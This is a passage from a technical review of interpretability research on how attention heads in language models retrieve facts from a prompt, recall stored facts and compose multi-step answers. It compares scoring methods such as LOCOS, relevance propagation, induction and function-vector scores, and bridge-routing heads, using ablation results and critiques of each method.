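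In their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, the answer is "Yuki" and the needle takes up 12 of 3,000 tokens. One needle token, "Kiasma" (a museum in Helsinki), gets 0.08 of the head's attention and contributes 1.3. The 12 needle tokens together contribute 4.7, and the other 2,988 contribute 58.3. Scaling the second figure gives

$$\Phi^{-} = \frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 = 0.23$$

so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47 at this step. Token for token, the needle contributes about 20 times as much as the rest of the text. However, 93% of what this head adds to "Yuki" in total comes from outside the needle. LOCOS measures how concentrated a head's contribution is in the needle, and a head can score well even if most of its contribution comes from elsewhere.

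The older score is a special case of LOCOS when a head writes the token it reads, puts most of its attention on one position, and writes different tokens in nearly unrelated directions. The older score then counts a copy at a step exactly when the head's LOCOS score at that step is positive. On NoLiMa, the condition that the head writes the token it reads does not hold.

### Removing the highest-scoring heads

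Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on six models by replacing each selected head's query with its average over 50 trials. The head keeps its value and output matrices, but it attends roughly evenly instead of focusing on relevant text. They scored the models' answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the correct one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 before any ablation.

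| How they ranked the heads | Top 5 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying, measured on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying, measured on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the score almost to zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

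They ran these tests on 800 trials they had not used for scoring. But *Tagging-Augmented Generation* counts only 58 needle-question pairs in the whole benchmark, so the trials reuse a small set of facts in texts of different lengths. These tests are therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold for new facts.

Unlike the copying score, LOCOS measures what heads write and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues built a control that makes the same comparison using attention weights instead of logit contributions. In Qwen3-8B, removing the control's top 50 heads lowered the NoLiMa score to 0.148, compared with 0.337 for heads chosen by the copying score. More than half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying score therefore did not depend on measuring what heads write.

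The benefit of measuring it varied by model. The second column below compares ROUGE-L after removing the top LOCOS heads with ROUGE-L after removing the control's. A lower score for LOCOS means that its heads were more important. The third column shows the locations of the ten groups of heads that scored highest under LOCOS. The heads in a group share keys and values.

| Model | LOCOS compared with the attention-only control | Layers of the top ten groups |
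|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Lower (0.000 against 0.148 for 50 heads) | 29–34 of 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | Similar | 30–38 of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lower (0.077 against 0.346 for 50 heads) | 54–62 of 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Lower | 0–47 of 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Higher (0.369 against 0.118 for 20 heads) | 41–53 of 62 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Similar | 27–57 of 64 |

A tuned lens only partly explained the reversal in Gemma-3-27B. It closed much of the gap when many heads were removed, but it was worse than plain LOCOS at choosing the first few to remove.

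Results on other tasks also differed by model family. MuSiQue asks questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong asks where an object ended up after a series of movements. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads from Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. In both Gemma models and OLMo, removing the copying heads reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than removing the LOCOS heads did. Removing the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

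### Checking what the heads are for

This test risks circularity, because removing heads that raise the answer's logit will naturally lower that logit. Gema and colleagues respond by removing the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mostly from outside the needle, and find that performance barely changes. However, they show in an appendix that a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and *lowers* the answer's logit. Removing such heads should not hurt performance, so the control is weaker than it looks. The losses on MuSiQue and BABILong are better evidence, because those benchmarks were not used to score the heads.

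Removing the top LOCOS heads left accuracy close to normal on 100 popular general-knowledge questions, city-and-country facts, and sums such as 47 + 23. For each method, Gema and colleagues subtracted the proportional loss on the general-knowledge questions from the proportional loss on NoLiMa. LOCOS had the largest difference in all six models.

Removing these heads left recall of well-known facts intact, so they are clearly not recall heads for such facts. It is less clear whether they serve prompt retrieval in general. The control questions are a sentence long, whereas the NoLiMa texts run to thousands of tokens, so the heads may matter only when the model has to search a long text. The sums also suggest this, because the model could still fetch 47 and 23 from the prompt without these heads. The heads are not specific to reworded questions, since removing them also harmed ordinary needle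 tests in five of the six models.

A head with a high LOCOS score also may not be important by itself. Gema and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B with activation patching, which takes later layers into account. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's output from the intact run, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Only 2 of the top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B were also on the LOCOS list. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS picked out heads in the first layer that patching did not. These heads may make a large direct contribution that later layers undo, or other heads may do the same job, so that restoring one makes little difference. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the top heads as important collectively.

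### Comparing relevance with and without a supplied text

LOCOS looks only for heads that use the prompt. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, score heads on a scale with prompt use at one end and stored knowledge at the other. They call the heads at the two ends in-context heads and parametric heads. (Studies of conflicting facts use the similar terms "context heads" and "memory heads".)

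They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the answer's logit and works backwards, dividing it at each layer among the components that produced it. Because the credit passes through later heads and MLP layers, a head can receive some for its indirect effects. If $r_{ik}$ is the $k$th number in a head's output at position $i$, before multiplication by $W_O$, the head's relevance to an answer $y$ is the sum of the positive shares:

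$$R_h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\bigl(R(r_{ik} \mid y),\, 0\bigr)$$

They measure relevance in two settings. In the open-book setting, the prompt includes a passage that contradicts what the model learned, such as one stating that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and they score the answer from the passage ("firefighter"). In the closed-book setting, the prompt contains only the question, and they score the stored answer ("boxer") in cases where the model gets it right. A head's difference score is

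$$D_h = \text{average } R_h(y_{\text{passage}}) - \text{average } R_h(y_{\text{stored}})$$

The 100 heads with the highest scores become in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest become parametric heads.

This fixed number leaves 824 of the 1,024 heads (80%) unlabelled in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 472 of the 672 (70%) in Gemma-2-9B. The rule would also select 100 heads at each end of the ranking in a model where only 20 had a clear preference. As in the ranking by Studdiford and Lupyan, heads that matter in both settings can end up in the middle.

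Counting only positive shares can overstate a head's effect. If one part of a head's output adds 3 to the answer and another subtracts 3, the head has a relevance of 3 but no net effect. The sum also covers every position, so the longer open-book prompts could raise some heads' scores.

### Removing in-context and parametric heads

To test the labels, Kahardipraja and colleagues disabled the selected heads by setting their attention weights to zero, then measured how much of the right answer still appeared in the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the type that should matter reduced this by 14–64%, depending on the dataset and setting. Removing all 100 reduced it by 44–69%, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The losses were also large on TriviaQA, even though they had chosen the heads using a different set of questions, NQ-Swap.

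Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by the copying score. Removing the parametric heads hardly affected open-book answers, and slightly improved them when the passage contradicted the stored fact. We would expect this improvement if the parametric heads had been pushing the model towards the stored answer.

Removing the in-context heads noticeably harmed closed-book answers too, even though there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that this is because the model still has to process the question. They therefore looked at which parts of the prompt the heads draw on when the model answers from a passage. They call the heads with the most relevance on the question "task heads" and those with the most relevance on the answer in the passage "retrieval heads". Task heads are most prominent in the middle layers and retrieval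 heads in later ones.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 40 heads of both kinds mostly had high difference scores, so the in-context group includes heads that read questions as well as heads that fetch answers. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, some task heads had negative scores, which puts them in the parametric group. Both settings require reading the question, so the comparison does not reliably classify the heads that do it.

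This may also explain why removing LOCOS heads left stored facts intact. LOCOS selects heads that write the answer directly from the needle. A head that reads the question and guides later heads would score low, so it would not be removed. The two studies used different models and questions, though, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Kahardipraja and colleagues then tried to reproduce each type of head's function in new prompts, using short biographies. They copied the task heads' outputs from a prompt with a question, such as where someone was born, into a different person's biography with no question. They inserted the parametric heads' outputs for one person into a question about another. They increased the retrieval heads' attention to a poem title hidden in a biography. The table shows how much of the intended answer appeared, with the result for random heads in brackets.

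| Model | Task heads: answers the missing question | Parametric heads: gives the first person's details | Retrieval heads: copies the poem title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% (18.0%) | 38.8% (6.7%) | 93.5% (15.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 88.5% (9.5%) | 44.0% (13.0%) | 97.0% (8.6%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.0% (7.5%) | 34.8% (6.8%) | 87.4% (3.9%) |

The results for task and retrieval heads are strong. Those for parametric heads are weaker, and they do not establish Kahardipraja and colleagues' proposal that these heads store the facts. They took the heads' outputs from prompts that named the first person. MLP layers could have retrieved that person's details before the heads produced these outputs, and the heads could have been passing the details on, as in Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

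They also used logit contributions to trace individual answers to either the passage or the model's memory. They calculated how much each retrieval head contributed to the logit of the token the model was about to produce, then trained a linear classifier on these scores to predict the answer's source. Given one answer from each source, the classifier would rank them correctly 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. These scores can therefore help identify where a particular answer came from, even when the heads are labelled imperfectly.

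### Mixed heads

A single score per head can hide separate contributions from different parts of the prompt. To separate them, Chughtai and colleagues added up the logit contributions from each part of a factual prompt. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the subject is "Michael Jordan" and the relation is "plays the sport of". They classified heads by comparing the average contributions to the right answer from these two parts:

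| Type | Rule | What it tends to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Subject head | The subject contributes more than 10 times as much as the relation | Facts about the subject, whether or not they answer the question |
| Relation head | The relation contributes more than 10 times as much as the subject | Many possible answers, such as a list of sports |
| Mixed head | Neither contributes more than 10 times as much as the other | Both |

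Head 15 in layer 22 of Pythia-2.8b is a mixed head. On the Michael Jordan prompt, it adds 0.397 to "basketball" from the subject and 1.026 from the relation, or about 1.42 in total. From the relation alone, its top word would be "games", at 1.082, but the subject adds more to "basketball" than to "games", which puts "basketball" first. On the Colosseum prompt, head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.960 to "Italy" from the subject and 0.304 from the relation.

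Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts covering 10 relations. Of the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Among components that raised the answer's logit, mixed heads supplied 27% of the total, subject heads 18%, relation heads 24% and MLP layers 30%. Removing only the mixed heads' direct contributions raised the model's loss on the sports prompts by 346%.

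They acknowledge that the 10-to-1 boundary is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of 3 to 1, the head that writes "Italy" would count as a subject head on the Colosseum prompt, because its ratio there is 3.2 to 1. They also define the types separately for each relation, so a head's type can change with the question.

Given these results, a positive logit contribution on a recall task is not enough to show that a head recalled the fact, or to label it a "recall head". A relation head raises "Italy" whenever the prompt asks for a country, regardless of the landmark, so it contributes to the right answer for the Colosseum even if it carries no knowledge of the Colosseum.

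A head may read information at one position that came from another. In Pythia-6.9b, one head attended only to the relation, yet it favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head stopped favouring the right sport. Earlier heads had evidently copied information about the player to the relation's position, where this head read it.

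### What each method selects

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* scores a head by how strongly it attends from the question to the relevant passages, averaged over the words of the question. Like the copying score, this score uses only attention, but it doesn't require the head to attend to the same word that the model produces.

| Method | Includes what the head writes | Includes effects through later layers | Heads it favours |
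|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score | No | No | Heads that attend to the word the model is producing |
| Query-focused score | No | No | Heads that locate relevant text |
| LOCOS | Yes | No | Heads that write the answer from the needle |
| Open-book minus closed-book relevance | Yes | Yes, approximately | Heads that use the prompt at one end, and stored facts at the other |
| Source-token attribution | Yes | No | Heads that write a recalled fact, sorted by where they read |

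The copying and query-focused scores select only partly the same heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64, compared with about 1 and 4 expected by chance. Masking the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail ordinary needle-in-a-haystack tests almost completely, while masking the top 32 copying heads reduced performance much less. The query-focused score was therefore better at finding the heads this simple copying task depends on, even though the copying score was based on that task. A researcher who reports a model's "retrieval heads" needs to specify which score selected them.

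### Between copying and composing

Suppose a prompt states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and that Omar works for Yuki. Three questions about this prompt show how to classify non-literal retrieval.

- "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" repeats the wording of the prompt, so the model can find the matching sentence and copy "Yuki".
- "Who has been to Dresden?" has the same answer, but the model also needs the stored fact that the opera house is in Dresden.
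- "Who works for the person who has been to Dresden?" requires the model to find Yuki in this way and then use the second statement to reach "Omar".

The second question requires some composition from the model as a whole, because it combines a stored fact with one from the prompt. But the head that writes "Yuki" may not do the combining. In the needle, "Yuki" comes before "Semper Opera House", so earlier heads could have copied the name to the opera house's position, as they copied the player's details in Pythia-6.9b. Earlier MLP layers could have added "Dresden" at the same position. The last head would then need only to find "Dresden" and write the name stored alongside it. On a map of its attention, the head would appear to infer the person from the opera house, even though it only copied a name already stored at that position.

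Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the opera house to "Yuki". If the head stopped contributing to "Yuki", the name must have come from earlier heads. Without such a test, a high LOCOS score on NoLiMa shows that a head fetches an answer that literal matching would miss, but not that it combines facts.

The large losses on MuSiQue also do not show whether these heads combine facts, because a model that cannot fetch the individual facts cannot combine them, whichever heads do the combining. Finding the heads that combine facts requires tracing how one head's output becomes another's input, which a score for direct contributions does not measure.

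## Finding the heads that work together to compose an answer

A head that recalls a fact can write the answer directly at the last position, where researchers can measure its contribution. Composing an answer usually takes several heads in different layers, with the later heads using what the earlier ones wrote. Any one of these heads may look like an ordinary copying head, so researchers also look for the links between them.

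### How one head's output reaches another

Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can affect a later one through any of the three. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied an example of each in GPT-2 small.

| What the earlier head changes | Effect on the later head | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Changes what it looks for | A head that steers attention away from "John" changes where a Name Mover attends |
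| Key | Changes which positions match | A head that copies the previous token helps an induction head find what followed that token |
| Value | Changes what it passes on | A head that detects the second "John" supplies the information that a steering head passes on |

If two heads work together, the later one should read from the directions in which the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for this based on the weights alone. If $W_1$ is the earlier head's writing matrix and $W_2$ the later head's reading matrix, the composition score is

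$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert \, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ measures the overall size of a matrix. The score is zero if the later head ignores everything the earlier one writes.

In GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues got a clearer signal by splitting each head's matrix into 64 components that each write in a single direction. In one steering head, a single component's score with a Name Mover was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

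They then deleted components one at a time and measured the Name Mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting a steering head's highest-scoring component generally cut this difference by 7–14%. The effect is modest, but each edit removed only one direction from one of the circuit's four steering heads. The method found narrow channels for the query and value links but not for the key link, which the induction circuit uses.

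### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "blick dax wug blick". An induction circuit predicts "dax", because "dax" followed "blick" the first time. It does this with two heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies the token it finds there:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blick | – |
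| 2 | dax | blick |
| 3 | wug | dax |
| 4 | blick | wug |

In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms a query from "blick" and compares it with keys built from the last column. Position 2 matches. If its score is 6 and the other three positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 3} = 0.99$$

The head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score of "dax".

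One layer is not enough, because all the heads in a layer run at the same time. The key at position 2 would contain only "dax" and its position, not the fact that "blick" came before it. On the standard test with repeated random tokens, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) requires an induction head both to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and to make that following token more likely.

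In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) watched this circuit form in small attention-only models. They trained the models on sequences containing a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on 25-token segments with different token frequencies. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common, but a two-layer model abruptly learned to copy after about 2,000 training steps. At the same time, the directions its first layer wrote to came to match the directions its second layer read from. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than 740 segments, the two-layer model failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise the segments if the pool was small.

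Plain induction is better described as prompt retrieval, because the answer is a token copied from the prompt after a single match, even though one of the two heads depends on the other's output. The case for composition is stronger when the match is inexact. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads that help translate a sentence word by word. These heads find the corresponding word in the other language and predict a translation of the word that follows it. The translation need not appear in the prompt, so the model has to combine a word it locates in the prompt with stored knowledge. Olsson and colleagues give examples of this but could not establish the mechanism in general, and most of their evidence for large models is correlational.

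### Function-vector heads

The correct completion of a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" is "dry", which an induction head cannot copy because the word does not appear in the prompt. Function-vector heads help by writing a vector that represents the task, which here is to give a word's opposite.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head $a$ as a function-vector head, they average its output over intact prompts for a task to get $\bar a$. They then shuffle the example answers, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average output:

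$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the right answer. If inserting the head's output raises the probability of "dry" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15. They scored induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens.

In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads. In the others, they overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

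To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of one kind but spared any in the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more.

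A different measure gives the opposite result. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads reduced in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

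Function-vector heads can supply a task when the examples in the prompt don't show it. In most of the models, adding the combined output of the top heads to a prompt with shuffled answers restored most of the lost accuracy. However, when the task is to give opposites, the model has probably stored "dry" as the opposite of "wet", so the heads only select which stored association to use. A function-vector head can therefore serve recall as well as composition.

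### Heads that track roles

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used random tokens to rule out stored associations. One prompt gives the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then asks the model to complete "ks ixe". The examples follow an ABA pattern, so the answer is "ks". With an ABB pattern, the answer would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of such prompts right.

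Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head work in sequence. Symbol-abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example and mark each one's role as A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next role from the sequence of roles. Heads in later layers then find the token with that role and copy it. These last heads are prompt-retrieval heads, which the paper calls "retrieval heads".

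To find heads that carry roles, they paired each prompt with another that has the same answer but a different rule:

- ABA: "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe" → "ks"
- ABB: "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks" → "ks"

They copied a head's output from the ABB prompt into a run on the ABA prompt. The answer to both prompts is "ks", so if the output carries only the answer, copying it should change nothing. If it carries the rule, the model should shift towards "ixe", the second token in the incomplete example. A head's score is the change in the logit of "ixe" relative to the logit of "ks". For example, if "ks" led by 4.0 before copying and 3.5 after, the head scores 0.5.

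Removing heads of any of the three kinds, starting with the highest-scoring, quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only once almost every head in the model was gone. This result is much clearer than the one for Studdiford and Lupyan's abstraction-sensitive heads, which mattered about as much as random heads. However, in the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues used only 20 prompts to find the heads and another 20 to test them.

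They found all three kinds in models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no clear symbol-abstraction heads.

Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated strongly with function-vector scores (r = 0.86) but hardly at all with scores for ordinary induction heads (r = 0.11). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. In the first version of their paper, they calculated both sets of scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so some of the agreement may come from using the same task. They also found the three-stage pattern in letter-string and verbal analogies, but head scores on the verbal analogies had low or even negative correlations with scores on the other tasks. The model may therefore use the same procedure with different heads for different tasks.

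The roles are not perfectly abstract either, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head also contain some information about the particular tokens. But a classifier trained on these outputs to tell ABA from ABB was more than 98% accurate on tokens it had not seen.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on similar patterns. Three symbol-abstraction heads appeared in the first layer. The other two kinds of head did not appear, and the model instead applied the rule by gradually transforming the vector at the last position.

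They measured abstraction with a flip rate. At the token that reveals the rule, they replaced the average signal for ABA with the one for ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often the model gave the other rule's answer. Models trained with 100 tokens and two rules solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%, compared with 95% for models trained with ten rules. A model can therefore succeed on new prompts without using abstract roles.

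Li and Webb exposed the shortcut with a harder test. They trained some models with half the tokens appearing only as A and half only as B, then tested them with these assignments reversed. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

Abstraction also does not require attention. A network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Evidence that a model uses abstract roles therefore does not show that its attention heads compute them.

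### A shared channel between heads

Song and colleagues also looked for links between heads in pretrained models. They propose that earlier heads write intermediate results in a small set of directions, the "bridge subspace", and that later heads read from the same directions. They tested this in two ways on text in which a random segment repeats.

The first test exchanged QK matrices among induction heads. If these heads all read from a shared channel, they should be roughly interchangeable. The exchange reduced the probability of the right token only mildly, while substituting QK matrices from random heads reduced it sharply. The same pattern held for OV matrices from previous-token heads.

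The second test cut the link between heads in GPT-2, using 50 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, extracted from the induction heads' QK matrices. Editing a quarter of the model's heads so that their QK circuits could not use those dimensions sharply reduced copying accuracy. Restricting the circuits to only those 50 dimensions reduced it slightly. This is more direct evidence of a link than removing whole heads would be, although editing a quarter of the heads may also have cut other links.

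Induction heads matter for more than random tokens. Song and colleagues replaced the names in Mary-and-John prompts, and the labels in a classification task, with arbitrary symbols. Removing 50 induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on the altered prompts but hardly affected accuracy on the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that models can rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts but must infer the meaning of the symbols from the text.

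They also tested models that write out their reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second version of the test below uses 12 problem templates with random numbers and with symbols in place of names.

| Model and test | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, GSM8K | 250 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama2-70B, symbols | 250 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
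| Llama3-70B, GSM8K | 250 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-70B, symbols | 250 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Removing only 100 induction heads from Llama3-70B did not lower its accuracy on GSM8K and lowered it by 0.01 on the version with symbols, so the model seems to have many spare induction heads. Song and colleagues suggest that these heads may matter because written reasoning involves copying earlier results into later steps. If so, the heads would support a composed answer without doing the arithmetic.

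These losses seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little. The tasks differ, since an arbitrary label has to come from the prompt, while "dry" can come from memory. Song and colleagues also did not exclude function-vector heads, so losing those may account for some of the damage.

### Two-step questions

Copying tasks need only one match, but two-step questions require the model to find an intermediate answer, called the bridge, and use it to find the final one.

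Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on chains of this kind. Given the prompt "Ann → Ben, Cal → Dee, Ben → Eve, Dee → Fay, Ann", the model has to follow two arrows from Ann to reach Eve.

1. In the first layer, each name after an arrow copies the name before it. The position of "Ben" now also contains "Ann", and the position of "Eve" also contains "Ben".
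2. In the second layer, the final "Ann" finds the position containing a copied "Ann" and copies "Ben" from it.
3. In the third layer, the last position uses "Ben" to find the position containing a copied "Ben", and copies "Eve" as the answer.

The second and third heads both act as induction heads. Neither could answer the question alone, but they compose the answer when the third head searches for what the second one found. Skipping the model's MLP layers made almost no difference.

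The real prompts had five chains. For the first few hundred training steps, the model picked at random among the five possible endings, then switched abruptly to the right procedure after about 800 steps. Three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also guessed when the prompt contained an irrelevant chain, and a little fine-tuning corrected this.

When the facts are in the weights, the bridge never appears in the prompt. To answer "What is the capital of the country Rod Laver is from?", a model has to recall the bridge, Australia, and then Canberra. Kim, Choe and colleagues (*Bridge Routing Heads*, 2026) studied such questions in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in five languages. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately but could not guess the answer when part of the question was missing. Even so, Llama correctly answered only 3,538 of 10,059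 in English (35%).

They looked for heads that carry the bridge into the final answer. For each head, they estimated its importance $I$ for the first step alone (FH), the whole question (TH) and the second step alone (SH). They then calculated

$$\text{BRS} = z(I_{\text{FH}}) + z(I_{\text{TH}}) - z(I_{\text{SH}})$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average head. They selected high-scoring heads and dropped any whose removal did not make the right answer less likely.

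Removing the selected heads common to all five languages raised the model's loss on the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. Strengthening these shared heads corrected up to 51.7% of the answers that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. In the corrected cases, the models evidently contained the facts but had not used them.

However, some bridge-routing heads may recall the first fact rather than carry the bridge. A head that recalls Laver's nationality would also score highly, because it would be important for the first step and the whole question but not for "What is the capital of Australia?"

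Storing both facts may not be enough if the model cannot use the result of the first step in the second. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small transformers failed on unseen two-step combinations because of how they had learned the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second. Training had not linked the entity's two roles. Adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself allowed the models to make the connection. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar passing of the bridge from one step to the next inside a model. The bridge is already strong by layer 5 at the position of the first relation, and the final answer becomes more likely at the second relation only in later layers.

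### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

Developers train models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions or by rewarding right answers. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that become active through such training. They estimated which connections between components mattered most before and after this training, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the circuit found afterwards.

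Their main test used two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They zeroed about 5 to 10 heads at a time and measured accuracy on two years of AIME and the easier AMC, both mathematics competitions, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
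| 1.5B | Emergent "reasoning heads" | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads active only before training | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads found with trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent "reasoning heads" | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Heads active only before training | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Heads found with trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

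Removing the reasoning heads lowered all four scores in the smaller model but raised three of them in the larger one. The largest rise, on AIME 2024, was from 12 right answers to 16 out of 30. Even if no answer went from right to wrong, the McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.13, so the rise may be due to chance. Removing either of the other groups also raised the AIME score by 10 percentage points or more.

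These results undermine the claim that the 7B model needs its reasoning heads, though they do not show that removing such heads makes a model better at mathematics. The model may have other heads that do the same work, or the removed heads may have a different function. The evidence for the 1.5B model is also weak, because removing the heads active only before training did more damage on GPQA and AMC. Removing the trivia heads reduced every score to zero, which suggests general damage rather than the loss of a specific skill.

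The way Park and colleagues found the heads may explain part of this. They contrasted openings typical of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings typical of the original model. This contrast could pick out heads that produce the *style* of written reasoning.

They have stronger evidence from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they themselves trained on worked solutions. Removing about ten of the heads that emerged during this training cut every benchmark score sharply, often to near zero. But given the result for the trivia heads, such a drop cannot show that the heads are specific to reasoning.

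Some heads may also interfere with reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examines errors on problems with many steps and finds that removing any one of certain heads can correct a wrong answer while leaving right answers intact. Ablating a head can therefore raise accuracy, which would count against the claim that the head was helping on those questions.

### What would justify calling a head a composing head

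The model must first succeed on combinations it has not seen, in a task where no single match gives the answer. Invented facts or held-out combinations can ensure this, but new tokens alone cannot, as the models with a 5% flip rate show.

The head's contribution should also depend on both pieces of information together. In the chain from Ann to Eve, a researcher could replace the names in either premise with unrelated ones, keeping the length the same. If $c_{11}$ is the head's contribution to "Eve" with both premises intact, $c_{10}$ and $c_{01}$ its contributions with only one intact, and $c_{00}$ its contribution with neither, then the interaction is

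$$c_{11} - c_{10} - c_{01} + c_{00}$$

A head with contributions of 3.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 has an interaction of 2.6, so it needs both premises. A head with contributions of 3.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 0.1 has an interaction of 0. It responds to both premises but only adds their effects, as separate recall heads can do for "Italy". Even when a head has a large interaction, the premises could have been combined earlier in the model, with the head only passing on the result.

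The researcher therefore also has to cut the link. In Guo and colleagues' model, this would mean removing "Ben" from the third head's query while leaving the second head's output available to everything else. If the model then fails to reach "Eve", but still reaches it when an unrelated signal of the same size is cut, the third head depends on the second head's output. Removing either head entirely would not show this, because each might matter for a separate reason.

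Merullo and colleagues come close to running this test in GPT-2 small, and Song and colleagues come close for copying. The Kim and Park teams removed or strengthened whole heads, so their results don't show whether those heads combine information or only supply part of it.

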